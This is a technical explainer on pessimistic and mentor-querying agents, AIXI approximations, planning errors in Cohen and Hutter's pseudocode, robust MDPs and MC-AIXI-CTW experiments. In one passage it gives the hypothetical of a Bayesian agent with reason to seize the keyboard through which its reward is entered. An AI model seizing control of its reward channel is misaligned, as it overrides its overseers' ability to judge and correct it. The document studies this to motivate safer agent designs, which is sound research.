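# Computable approximations and toy experiments with pessimistic and mentor-querying agents

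## The ideal agents and what makes them impossible to run

Pessimistic agents and mentor-querying agents are designs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. A pessimistic agent holds several hypotheses about how the world works and follows the plan that does best under the least favourable hypothesis it still finds plausible. A mentor-querying agent leaves some decisions to a mentor, which is either a trusted human or a policy that people already know to be safe, and makes the rest itself. Both designs, which can be combined in one agent, are for unforeseen situations, where the designers could not have listed the forbidden outcomes in advance.

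The strongest theorems about pessimistic and mentor-querying agents come from universal artificial intelligence, a theory in which the agent weighs every hypothesis that a computer program can express. No computer can run such an agent, so researchers have built much simpler versions and tested them on toy problems. These versions use either a short list of hypotheses or a large family with enough structure that averaging over it takes little computation. How much of the theory still applies depends on which part of the ideal agent the designers removed.

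### From histories to AIXI

In the theory, an agent acts in a sequence of steps. At each step it picks an action, then receives an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the record of all the steps so far. A policy maps each history to an action, or to a probability for each action.

Most reinforcement learning assumes more than this, usually a finite set of states that each contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so that the agent can learn about a state by returning to it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that in a complex environment the exact same state rarely occurs twice. And if the environment changes over time, an action that was once safe in a state may no longer be safe there. So Cohen and Hutter let everything depend on the whole history.

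A world-model, written ν, is one complete hypothesis about the environment: for any history and any action, it gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) for every world-model in its model class, the set of hypotheses to which it gives non-zero probability. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the history grows:

w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × ν(o₁r₁ | a₁) × ν(o₂r₂ | a₁o₁r₁a₂) × …

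Each factor is the probability that ν assigned to the observation and reward that followed. If two models start with equal weights and assign probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 to what happened, their new weights (the posterior) are 0.75 and 0.25. A hypothesis outside the model class has weight zero, which no evidence can raise. The theorems below therefore assume realizability, meaning that the true environment, μ, is in the class.

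To compare policies the agent needs a score. The value of policy π in world-model ν, from history h onward, is the expected discounted reward:

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, and the (1 − γ) in front keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Put the largest model class that computation allows into this machinery and the result is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presented as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI predicts with the universal mixture, ξ, a weighted average over all computable world-models:

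ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Simpler worlds start with more weight, and ten extra bits divide a hypothesis's starting weight by about a thousand. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward under ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a review of possible routes to superintelligence, explains that this is optimal in the sense that no agent collects more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the same prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

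The universal mixture also predicts well. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives a bound on its errors. In a computable world whose shortest program is K bits long, the mixture's expected squared errors, summed over all time, are at most K ln 2. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693 over an infinite life, so the errors must shrink toward zero. The bound covers only the actions the agent takes, so the agent can stay wrong forever about actions it never tries.

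### The pessimistic agent

AIXI averages over its hypotheses. It will therefore try an untested action whenever the average looks good enough, even if one of the hypotheses in that average has the action ending in disaster. Cohen and Hutter replaced the average with a worst case. At every step their agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. These models form the plausible set. The pessimistic value of a policy is the lowest value it has in any of them, and the agent follows the policy whose pessimistic value is highest:

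max over π of [ min over plausible ν of V(π, ν, h) ]

β is the agent's pessimism parameter. The closer it is to 1, the more models enter the set, and the lower the worst case can go. The idea came from an earlier *optimistic* agent, which took the best case over a set of models so as to encourage exploration; the pessimistic agent turns the maximum into a minimum so as to discourage novelty.

Cohen and Hutter give an informal example of how this might help. Suppose a person enters the agent's reward at a keyboard, and two world-models fit the history equally well. In one, reward is whatever number is entered at the keyboard; in the other, it is how satisfied the person is with the agent's behaviour. A purely Bayesian agent has reason to seize the keyboard, if only to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its plausible set assigns seizing the keyboard no more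 value than it has under the satisfaction model, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter, and the argument requires the satisfaction model to have enough weight to be included in the set.

Pessimism on its own has an obvious cost, which is that an agent that shuns novelty stops learning. The mentor is there to supply the exploration. At any step the agent may let the mentor choose the action (a query). It keeps a second posterior over mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy, and updates this one only on steps where the mentor acted. Whether to query depends on three numbers:

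- X, the value of a randomly drawn mentor-model in a randomly drawn world-model, where the agent draws each with probability equal to its posterior weight;
- Y, the highest pessimistic value available to the agent;
- Z, a fresh random number that is always positive, for instance uniform between 0 and 2.

The agent queries if X > Y + Z. It also queries whenever Y = 0.

With Z uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of querying the mentor when X exceeds Y by 0.3, and it never queries when Y is positive and X is no higher than Y. So the agent asks most often when the mentor might get much more reward than the agent can count on by itself. The random draw follows Thompson sampling, an old method for balancing exploration against reward. It means that even an unlikely hypothesis occasionally triggers a query if the mentor does very well under it.

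The rule for Y = 0 acts as a brake. A pessimistic value of zero means that, whatever policy the agent picks, some plausible world-model predicts no reward ever again. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never drop below some small positive number. Under this assumption, zero reward occurs only in hypotheses, where it represents disaster, and the rule applies only finitely often.

### Two definitions of plausible

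Later papers defined the plausible set differently. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that only imitates a demonstrator. The agent keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all more likely ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same test to theories of the world to bound the probability that an action does harm. A smaller α makes the set larger, so α near 0 corresponds to β near 1.

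Take four world-models with posterior weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01:

| Model | Weight | Running total | Kept at β = 0.95 | Weight ÷ running total | Kept at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | yes | 0.33 | yes |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.99 | yes | 0.091 | no |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | no | 0.01 | no |

The β rule keeps three models, while the α rule keeps two because 0.09 is just under a tenth of 0.99. A difference of one model can change the agent's decision. Suppose a bold policy has values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 in the four models, and a timid policy has value 0.5 in all of them. The bold policy has the higher posterior average, 0.79 to 0.5. Its worst case over three models is 0.1, so an agent with β = 0.95 chooses the timid policy. Its worst case over two models is 0.8, so an agent that planned with α = 0.1 would choose the bold one.

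The two rules differ most when the posterior is flat. Given 1,000 models of equal weight, β = 0.95 keeps 951 of them. α = 0.1 keeps ten, which together hold 1% of the posterior, and which ten depends on how the program breaks ties. Bengio and colleagues show that the α set is always finite, though, and their argument gives a limit on its size that depends only on α and the weight of the top model. With α = 0.1 and a top weight of 0.6, the set can never have more than five members. A β set has no such limit. If the remaining 0.4 were spread evenly over a million models, β = 0.95 would keep most of them.

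Safety depends on whether the true hypothesis is in the α set. For the imitating agent, Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there for the agent's whole life with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. If w is one in a million, 99% confidence requires an α of one in a hundred million. Nobody knows w in advance, so someone has to estimate it, and the paper gives no general method for doing so.

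### What Cohen and Hutter proved

The pessimistic agent has two guarantees. The first is *mentor-level performance*: in the limit, the value of the agent's own policy is at least the value of the mentor's, with probability 1. The second is *vanishing queries*: the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero, also with probability 1. Both theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the class of world-models and the mentor's actual policy is in the class of mentor-models. Each class must be countable, and every member must start with a positive weight. Cohen and Hutter also use the assumption about positive rewards, and they need the noise Z to have some chance of being arbitrarily small. They do not need states that recur or an environment that restarts.

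These two results are asymptotic. They don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor or how many queries it makes, and it could make infinitely many even as its probability of querying shrinks to zero. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they knew of none for general environments except bounds on prediction error for the actions taken. Bounds on regret (the shortfall against the best policy) are impossible in general environments because these may contain traps, where a single wrong action can't be undone.

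The pessimistic agent at least matches its mentor's performance, and it can do better. In a toy example from the paper, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, worth a reward of 1, and tails, worth 1/2. At any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. So more pessimism does not turn the agent into a copy of its mentor, a possibility Cohen and Hutter say they had wondered about. It does make the agent less and less likely ever to take an action that the mentor would never take, at least where a program can check that condition with little enough computation.

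That last property is a special case of *respect for precedent*, the safety guarantee. Fix any event E, for instance some kind of catastrophe, that has not happened yet. With high probability the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time; only the mentor might. The designers do not have to be able to describe E, or to recognise it when it happens. And this guarantee is not asymptotic. It covers the agent's whole life from the first step, with probability at least

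1 − (1 − β) / w(μ′)

where w(μ′) is the prior weight of a particular world-model, μ′, which is identical to the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward for ever after. Hence the extra assumption: the model class has to contain μ′ as well as the truth. Cohen and Hutter secure this by taking as their class every world-model that runs within some limit on time and memory (polynomial time, say), and by restricting E to events that a program can detect within a matching limit.

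By the formula, β must be extremely close to 1 when w(μ′) is small. If w(μ′) is one in a million, β = 0.99 guarantees nothing, and 99% assurance requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter think this is less of a problem than it looks, since the mentor could choose every action for an initial period, and the weight of the true model would typically rise considerably before the agent took over. But in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting, and to be less likely to beat the mentor. He was unsure how useful it would be at the settings where people could feel confident in its safety. The performance theorem doesn't resolve this concern, because although it holds at every β below 1, it describes performance in the limit and doesn't bound how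 long the agent takes to reach it.

### Three obstacles to running them

These definitions can't be run as programs because they require an uncomputable average, a posterior that takes too much computation to calculate, and an exponential search. These problems are separate, so an approximation can remove one and leave the others unchanged.

The universal mixture ξ averages over all computable world-models, which a machine can list only as programs. Some of these programs stall and never produce another prediction. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions. The mixture therefore has to include defective hypotheses, called *semimeasures*, whose probabilities for the next step may add up to less than 1. A machine can approximate ξ from below by running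 more programs for longer, but it cannot in general determine how far below ξ its approximation still is.

AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not computable for any choice of universal Turing machine. By default it is not even limit computable, which means that no program's successive outputs eventually settle on AIXI's actions. An agent that comes within a chosen ε of the optimum is limit computable if its value function also counts the rewards in futures that break off early. Even then, an observer could not tell when the program's current output had become a good one.

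*From AGI to ASI* notes that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear improvements. Incomputability also means that realizability can fail, even for this enormous class. AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains another AIXI lies outside AIXI's own hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the mixture's predictions need not converge to the truth in such worlds.

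Limiting the running time of the hypotheses removes the incomputability. Cohen and colleagues observe that their imitator becomes computable if its hypotheses are the programs that run in linear time. But updating the posterior can still take far too much computation. According to Veness and colleagues, an agent with a finite class of models can update its weights at each step in time proportional to the number of models. That is practical for a few thousand models, but there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, each a candidate program, and 100 bits is short for a program.

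Bengio and colleagues list efficient estimation of the posterior among their open problems, and they mainly hope to train a neural network to estimate it. They add that the α set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. One reason is that a random sample of models gives a decent estimate of an average, but a worst case can depend on a single low-weight model that the sample missed.

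Even if the posterior were already computed, the agent would still have to find the best policy. The exact method, *expectimax*, works through every possible future up to some horizon, taking the maximum over actions and the average over the observations and rewards that might follow. Its running time grows exponentially with the horizon. With 4 actions and 10 possible combinations of observation and reward, looking ten steps ahead requires checking about 10¹⁶ futures. At γ = 0.99, the agent has to look 459 steps ahead to ensure that the rewards it ignores change the value by less than 0.01, and the number of futures then has 736 digits.

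The amount of computation blows up because the agent plans over histories, which never repeat. In a known world with a modest number of recurring states, a program can compute each state's value once and reuse it, and Leike and Hutter note that planning there takes only polynomial time. Pessimism adds more computation because the agent must evaluate a policy in every member of the plausible set.

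Veness and colleagues split AIXI into a learning half and a planning half and looked for a less compute-intensive algorithm for each. Cohen and Hutter did not attempt that for the pessimistic agent. They give pseudocode for a version that is optimal to within ε, but say that the agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple. They suggest that tractable approximations may preserve the results in practice, or perhaps even in theory.

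## The pessimistic agent written as an algorithm

Cohen and Hutter give pseudocode for the pessimistic agent in an appendix. Algorithm 1 finds the plausible set, and Algorithm 2 plans against that set and decides whether to query the mentor. Algorithm 1 can run forever in one rare case. More seriously, Algorithm 2 does not compute the pessimistic value as the agent's definition specifies it.

### Algorithm 1: finding the plausible set

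A model's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the history, divided by the sum of these products over all models. If the class is infinite, no program can finish that sum, so Algorithm 1 bounds it. No model can give the history a probability above 1, so each model's product is at most its prior weight. The models the program has not yet checked can therefore add at most their total prior weight to the sum.

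The program takes a list of models with the heaviest prior first, a history and a threshold (β, when the agent wants its plausible set). It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the next model and subtract its prior weight from R, the prior weight still unchecked. R starts at 1.
2. Multiply the model's prior weight by the probability it gave to each observation and reward in the history. Add the product to S, the sum over checked models.
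3. Set a cutoff equal to the prior weight of the next model on the list. Any checked model at or above the cutoff ranks ahead of every unchecked one, or at worst ties with it.
4. Sort the checked models by their products and add them to a candidate set from the top down, stopping at the cutoff.
5. After each addition, apply a coverage test: is C / (S + R) above the threshold, where C is the candidates' combined weight? The true sum is at most S + R, so if the answer is yes, the candidates certainly hold enough of the posterior.
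6. If the candidates pass, apply a minimality test: without its newest member, is the set's weight divided by S at or below the threshold? The true sum is at least S, so if the answer is yes, the set certainly needs that member, and the program returns the set. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

For example, let the prior weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with β = 0.8. Suppose the first three models gave the history probabilities of 0.02, 0.4 and 0.08, and every later model gave it zero. The products are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01, so model 2 has 83% of the posterior and is the only model in the plausible set. The program cannot determine this after evaluating three models, because a later model might give the history a higher probability.

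| Models checked | R | Share that model 2 certainly holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 41% | continue |
| 6 | 0.016 | 74% | adding model 1 gives 81%, but the set may not need it; continue |
| 8 | 0.004 | 81% | return model 2 |

The same program handles mentor-models, using the probabilities they gave to the mentor's actions. The printed pseudocode multiplies these probabilities over every step of the history, but the agent's definition counts only the steps on which the mentor acted, so an implementation has to skip the other steps.

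### When it halts

Algorithm 1 can handle an infinite class of models under three conditions. A program must be able to list the models in order of prior weight. The weights must add up to exactly 1, or R never falls to zero and the coverage test may never succeed. Each model must also return its probabilities in finite time and in a form the program can compare with the threshold, such as exact fractions. The universal mixture doesn't meet these conditions, because some of its programs stall and its weights 2^(−K(ν)) are not computable.

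The classes in the safety theorem, such as all world-models that run in polynomial time, do better but are still awkward. Cohen and Hutter define these models as programs that use random bits to *sample* observations. One can get a probability from such a program by running it on every possible string of random bits. The time limit makes the number of strings finite, but that number doubles with each bit the program reads.

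Even when these conditions hold, Algorithm 1 can fail to halt. For example, with the halving prior, no history and a threshold of 1/2, the top model holds exactly half the posterior, not more than half, so the correct answer is the top two models. But the minimality test divides 0.5 by S, which is always slightly below 1, so the result is always slightly above 0.5 and the program never returns. This happens only when the top few models hold exactly the threshold's share of the posterior and there is always more posterior weight left to find. Only countably many thresholds can have this problem, so a randomly drawn one avoids it with probability 1. Outside this case, the program halts as long as some model gave the history a positive probability, which realizability guarantees with probability 1.

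The running time is a bigger worry because it grows with the length of the history. Suppose the agent has watched 30 fair coin flips that no model predicts better than chance. Every product is at most 2⁻³⁰ times a prior weight, so with β = 0.9 the coverage test can't succeed until R is below a ninth of 2⁻³⁰. With the halving prior, this takes at least 34 models. With a prior of 1/(i(i + 1)) on the i-th model, it takes nearly ten billion, and that number doubles with each further flip. A prior over programs is probably closer to the second case, since many programs have similar lengths and so get similar weights.

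### Algorithm 2: planning and querying

Algorithm 2 first fixes how far ahead to look:

k = ⌈log ε / log γ⌉

Rewards more than k steps away can add at most γᵏ to a value, which is no more than ε. The program lists every possible future of k steps and scores each by its discounted rewards. It then works backward from the ends of these futures to the present, giving each partial future h the value

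V(h) = max over a of [ min over plausible ν of Σ ν(o, r | h, a) × V(h, a, o, r) ]

where the sum runs over all observations and rewards that could follow action a. The value at the present moment is Y, and the action that achieves it is the one the agent intends to take.

If Y is zero, the agent queries the mentor. Otherwise it samples a mentor-model and a world-model from its two posteriors. To draw each sample, the pseudocode picks a random threshold between 0 and 1, runs Algorithm 1 with it, and keeps only the last model added to the set. For example, with posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, the second model is the last one added whenever the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.9, so it is picked 30% of the time, which matches its posterior weight. X is the value of the sampled mentor-model in the sampled world-model, and the agent queries if X > Y + Z. It repeats this procedure from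 scratch on the next step.

Every part of this is finite, so the agent is computable whenever Algorithm 1 halts, but it is impractical to run at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Four actions, ten observations and two rewards give 80 possibilities per step, or 80⁴⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁸³ futures. The smallest interface that leaves the agent any choice, with two actions, one observation and two rewards, still gives 3 × 10²⁶ futures, and at a billion futures per second, one decision would take about ten billion years. A computer that can evaluate a few billion futures can search five steps ahead in the 80-possibility world, but a five-step horizon is long enough for ε = 0.01 only if γ is below about 0.4.

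When Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is intractable, they are mostly referring to the posterior. They make so few assumptions that they can't ensure anyone could compute it, and they expect better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning to help their agent too. But there are still 80⁴⁴ futures to consider even if the class contains only two models. X is the easier half of the planning because it is a plain average, which a program can estimate from simulated futures. Y alternates maxima and minima, which are harder to estimate by sampling.

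### The minimum is in the wrong place

The agent's definition sets a policy's pessimistic value to its lowest total value under any single plausible model, so the same model applies to the whole future. Algorithm 2 instead takes the minimum at each step of the recursion, so the worst outcome can come from a different model each time.

Suppose the agent makes one choice, which determines its next two rewards. A late-reward model predicts that a risky action gives 0.1 and then 0.9, while an early-reward model predicts 0.9 and then 0.1. Neither model's prediction of the second reward depends on what the first reward turns out to be. Both models predict that a safe action gives 0.3 twice. We ignore discounting for now.

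| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action, late-payment model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Risky action, early-payment model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Risky action, stepwise minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Safe action, either model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The risky action is worth 1.0 under both models, so the agent as defined takes it. Algorithm 2 scores the risky action at 0.2 and takes the safe one. The 0.2 corresponds to a world where both payments are low, and neither model describes such a world.

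The planner reaches that result because it calculates the plausible set once, from the real history, and uses the same set throughout its lookahead. A first reward of 0.1 would refute the early-payment model, yet the planner still uses that model to predict the second reward. Updating the set inside the lookahead would repair this example, but would require running Algorithm 1 at every point in every future. The update wouldn't repair a noisier version in which one reward leaves both models plausible.

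Algorithm 2 is not, in general, an ε-optimal approximation of Cohen and Hutter's agent, though they present it as one. A smaller ε lengthens the horizon but does not narrow the gap between 1.0 and 0.2. Discounting does not fix this either, because the two planners disagree in this example at any γ above 1/3.

Stepwise planning has a practical advantage, because searching over whole policies looks even harder. With four actions and twenty combinations of observation and reward, a two-step policy consists of a first action and a reply to each of the twenty combinations, so there are 4²¹ such policies, over four trillion. For three steps, there are about 10²⁵³ policies, while Algorithm 2 has to consider 512,000 futures. Methods that avoid enumerating policies may do much better, but the appendix doesn't offer one.

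### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Operations researchers faced the same problem in robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the setting with recurring states that most reinforcement learning assumes. In the robust version, the next-state probabilities are known only to lie in some *uncertainty set*, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case. This is like planning against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst member of the set.

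Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed that stepwise planning gives the right answer if the set of models is *rectangular*, because the stepwise minimum then equals the minimum over whole models. In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice of probabilities at one step doesn't limit its choices at any other. A set of two world-models, each with its own consistent account of the future, is not normally rectangular. To make the set of late-payment and early-payment models rectangular, the designers would have to add a world where both payments are low and one where both are high.

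Iyengar himself warns about rectangularity with the example of an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, tells the player whether it is green, and only later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion, but a stepwise planner treats the two announcements as if they came from separate urns. Suppose the urn can have any number of blue balls from 0 to 60. The worst case at the first announcement is an urn with no blue balls, where the chance of "not green" is only 1/3. The worst case at the second is an urn with 60 blue balls, where a ball that isn't green has a 1/3 chance of being red. The planner multiplies these to get a 1/9 chance of red, so it undervalues a bet on red threefold.

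Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for a fixed policy, a stepwise minimum computes the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set. They also prove that among convex, compact sets, only rectangular ones make this recursion correct for every choice of rewards and discount factor. So a tidier recursion of the same kind would not fix the error in Algorithm 2.

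*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), includes a proof that, without rectangularity, evaluating the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets. The pessimistic agent avoids this particular difficulty because its plausible set is finite, so a program can evaluate the policy in each model and keep the lowest result. For suitable rectangular sets, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) presents a robust planning algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as ordinary planning. In Iyengar's tests with 2,000 states, ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, robust value iteration took about 650 seconds, compared with 136 for ordinary value iteration.

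Those running times depend on recurring states, which the pessimistic agent does not rely on. Cohen and Hutter also object that this kind of robust planning needs approximate knowledge of the probabilities everywhere, which the agent could get only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

### What the substitution does to the agent

The stepwise minimum can only make the agent more pessimistic. At each step the planner can pick whichever model is worst, including the same model every time, so a policy's stepwise score is never higher than its true worst case.

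The guarantee of respect for precedent depends on μ′, the model in which reward stops permanently once some event E happens. While μ′ is in the plausible set, any action that would cause E has a pessimistic value of zero. Its stepwise score can't be higher, so it is also zero. Algorithm 2 then either finds an action with a positive score or queries the mentor, as the proof requires. The safety argument seems to carry over unchanged, provided Algorithm 1 returns the exact plausible set.

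The drawback is worse performance, because a lower Y means more queries. In the two-payment example, divide the totals by two so that values stay between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the risky action. Then X is 0.5. The agent as defined has Y = 0.5 and never asks. Algorithm 2 has Y = 0.3, so with Z uniform between 0 and 2 it asks 10% of the time, even though its models agree on this choice.

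Stepwise planning also undervalues information. Grand-Clément uses a two-model example to prove that the best robust policy may have to learn from its history, and a variant of that example shows what Algorithm 2 would miss. From a starting point, the agent can go left, go right, or wait, which pays 0.2 per step. Each trip left or right takes two steps. The first pays 0.1, and the second pays 1 if the direction was right and 0.1 if it was wrong. The two models disagree about which direction is right. The sensible plan is to try one direction and then stick with whichever turns out to be right. With γ = 0.9, this plan is worth about 0.45 even if the first guess is wrong. But Algorithm 2's lookahead treats every trip as going the wrong way, however many trips the agent has already made. The agent therefore waits, and because it learns nothing by waiting, both models stay plausible.

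In that situation only a query can get the agent moving, and a single trip chosen by the mentor would settle which model is true. More generally, the gap between the two planners closes as the plausible models come to agree, since there is then nothing left to recombine. This gives some reason to hope that Algorithm 2 also reaches mentor-level performance, to within ε. But Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on the agent's policy having the highest worst-case value over whole models. The policy that Algorithm 2 finds doesn't have this property, so the stepwise agent would need its own proof.

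## Context-tree weighting with Monte Carlo planning

Cohen and Hutter's pseudocode is impractical because it has to compute a posterior over a large class of world-models and then search through every future. MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known runnable approximation of AIXI, replaces both steps with ones that need much less computation. Veness and colleagues built it from context-tree weighting, which averages over a very large family of simple world-models, and ρUCT, a planner that samples futures instead of listing them all. The agent isn't pessimistic and has no mentor, but it is a natural starting point for anyone who wants to run a pessimistic agent with more than a few thousand world-models.

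### Averaging over context trees

The agent writes every action, observation and reward as bits, and predicts the bits of the next observation and reward one at a time. It predicts from counts. If it has seen *a* zeros and *b* ones in some context, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator gives

P(next bit is 1) = (b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

This estimate is 0.5 with no data and 0.875 after three ones in a row. Bayes' rule gives this estimate for a coin of unknown bias, under a prior that favours biases near 0 and 1. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1.

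A context is the last few bits of the history, and a *prediction suffix tree* determines how many of those bits matter. The tree branches on the last bit, then possibly on earlier bits one at a time, and each leaf has its own counts. Branches can differ in length. The correct tree is unknown, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. Each node at a depth less than D halves a tree's prior weight, which favours small trees.

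There are a lot of trees. *Context Tree Switching* counts them: *Context Tree Switching* (2011) gives 5 trees for D = 2, 677 for D = 4 and 458,330 for D = 5. For D = 32, the smallest depth in Veness and colleagues' experiments, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. Context-tree weighting nevertheless computes the exact average, using one rule at each node:

mixed(node) = ½ × KT(node) + ½ × mixed(child 0) × mixed(child 1)

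KT(node) is the probability that the estimator, updating after each bit, assigned to all the bits that followed the node's context. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers the trees that branch further. Trees cannot branch beyond depth D, so the mixed probability there is the KT probability.

An example with D = 2 is the sequence 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0, in which each bit after the second is the opposite of the bit two places earlier. The first two bits serve as the starting context, leaving eight to predict.

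| Context | Zeros and ones that followed | KT probability | Mixed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (the root) | 4 and 4 | 0.00107 | 0.00390 |
| Last bit 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.0234 | 0.0820 |
| Last bit 1 | 2 and 2 | 0.0234 | 0.0820 |
| Each of the four two-bit contexts | two of the same bit | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For the context "last bit 0", the rule gives ½ × 0.0234 + ½ × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.0820. At the root it gives ½ × 0.00107 + ½ × 0.0820 × 0.0820 = 0.00390, which is exactly the weighted average of the five trees' probabilities for the sequence. The correct tree, which always uses two bits, has 63% of the posterior. The tree that uses no context has 14%, the two trees that use a second bit after only one value of the last bit have about 11% each, and the tree that uses only the last bit has 2%.

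To predict the next bit, the program adds a hypothetical 1 to the sequence, recomputes the root and divides the new root value by the old one, which gives 0.00291 / 0.00390, or about 0.75. The extra bit changes only three nodes: the root, "last bit 0" and "last two bits 0". In general, an update changes D + 1 nodes, so the computation it takes grows linearly with depth.

The shortcut works because a tree's probability for a sequence is the product of its leaves' probabilities. With D = 4, a tree that branches at the root has 26 possible subtrees on each side, which gives 676 combinations. The sum of all 676 products equals the sum over one side times the sum over the other, so it can be computed from the two sums with a single multiplication. The same factoring applies at every level of the tree.

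The agent chooses its actions, so it doesn't need to predict them. Their bits become part of the context but don't change any counts. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) starts with one tree for all the bits of an observation and reward. The full version of the agent has a separate tree for each of those bits, and it scored no worse than the single-tree version and sometimes slightly better. The time per update does not depend on the length of the history, so the agent can run for millions of steps.

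### Planning from sampled futures

ρUCT builds a search tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the present and goes down through the part of the tree that already exists. Where the agent has to act, after an imagined history h, the planner picks the action a with the highest score:

V̂(ha) / (m × reward range) + C × √( ln T(h) / T(ha) )

V̂(ha) is the average return from that action so far, m is the remaining horizon, and T is the number of visits. The second term is a bonus that is larger for actions the planner has tried less often. After 100 visits to h, an action it has tried 10 times gets a bonus of 0.68 C, while one it has tried 90 times gets 0.23 C. This rule is called an *upper confidence bound*. When it is the environment's turn to respond, the planner samples an observation and reward from the context trees.

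When a simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds one new node and plays random actions up to the horizon (the *rollout*). It then updates the average return of every node the simulation passed through (the *backup*). When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

Sampling avoids most of the exponential search. In a 4 × 4 gridworld from the experiments, an exhaustive 12-step search would cover about 69 billion futures, while ρUCT ran 500 simulations. ρUCT also updates the context trees along each imagined future and undoes the updates afterwards, so it can in principle recommend an action because of what the agent would learn from it. Cohen and Hutter's Algorithm 2 undervalues information because it keeps its plausible set fixed during the lookahead.

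In practice the horizon is usually too short for that to be enough, so Veness and colleagues also made the agent take random actions at a declining rate. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports gridworld experiments in which the sampling-based planner did worse in a deterministic world than in a noisy one. The agent rejected hypotheses so quickly that its posterior became sparse, which made planning over a short horizon difficult.

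### The test problems and scores

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pacman. The agent started each problem without knowing the rules.

In Tiger, there is a tiger behind one door and gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time. Extended Tiger adds a chair. The agent can learn from listening only while seated but must stand up before it can open a door, and the reward for finding the gold is 30. In the 4 × 4 grid, every observation is identical, so the agent has to infer its position from the moves it has made. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards.

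The table shows what the agent needed to reach optimal or nearly optimal play. Each score is the average reward per step over 5,000 steps without exploration. The last column is for an agent that uses a simpler planner instead of ρUCT. This planner tries each possible first action and then plays randomly.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Score | Score with simpler planner |
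|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
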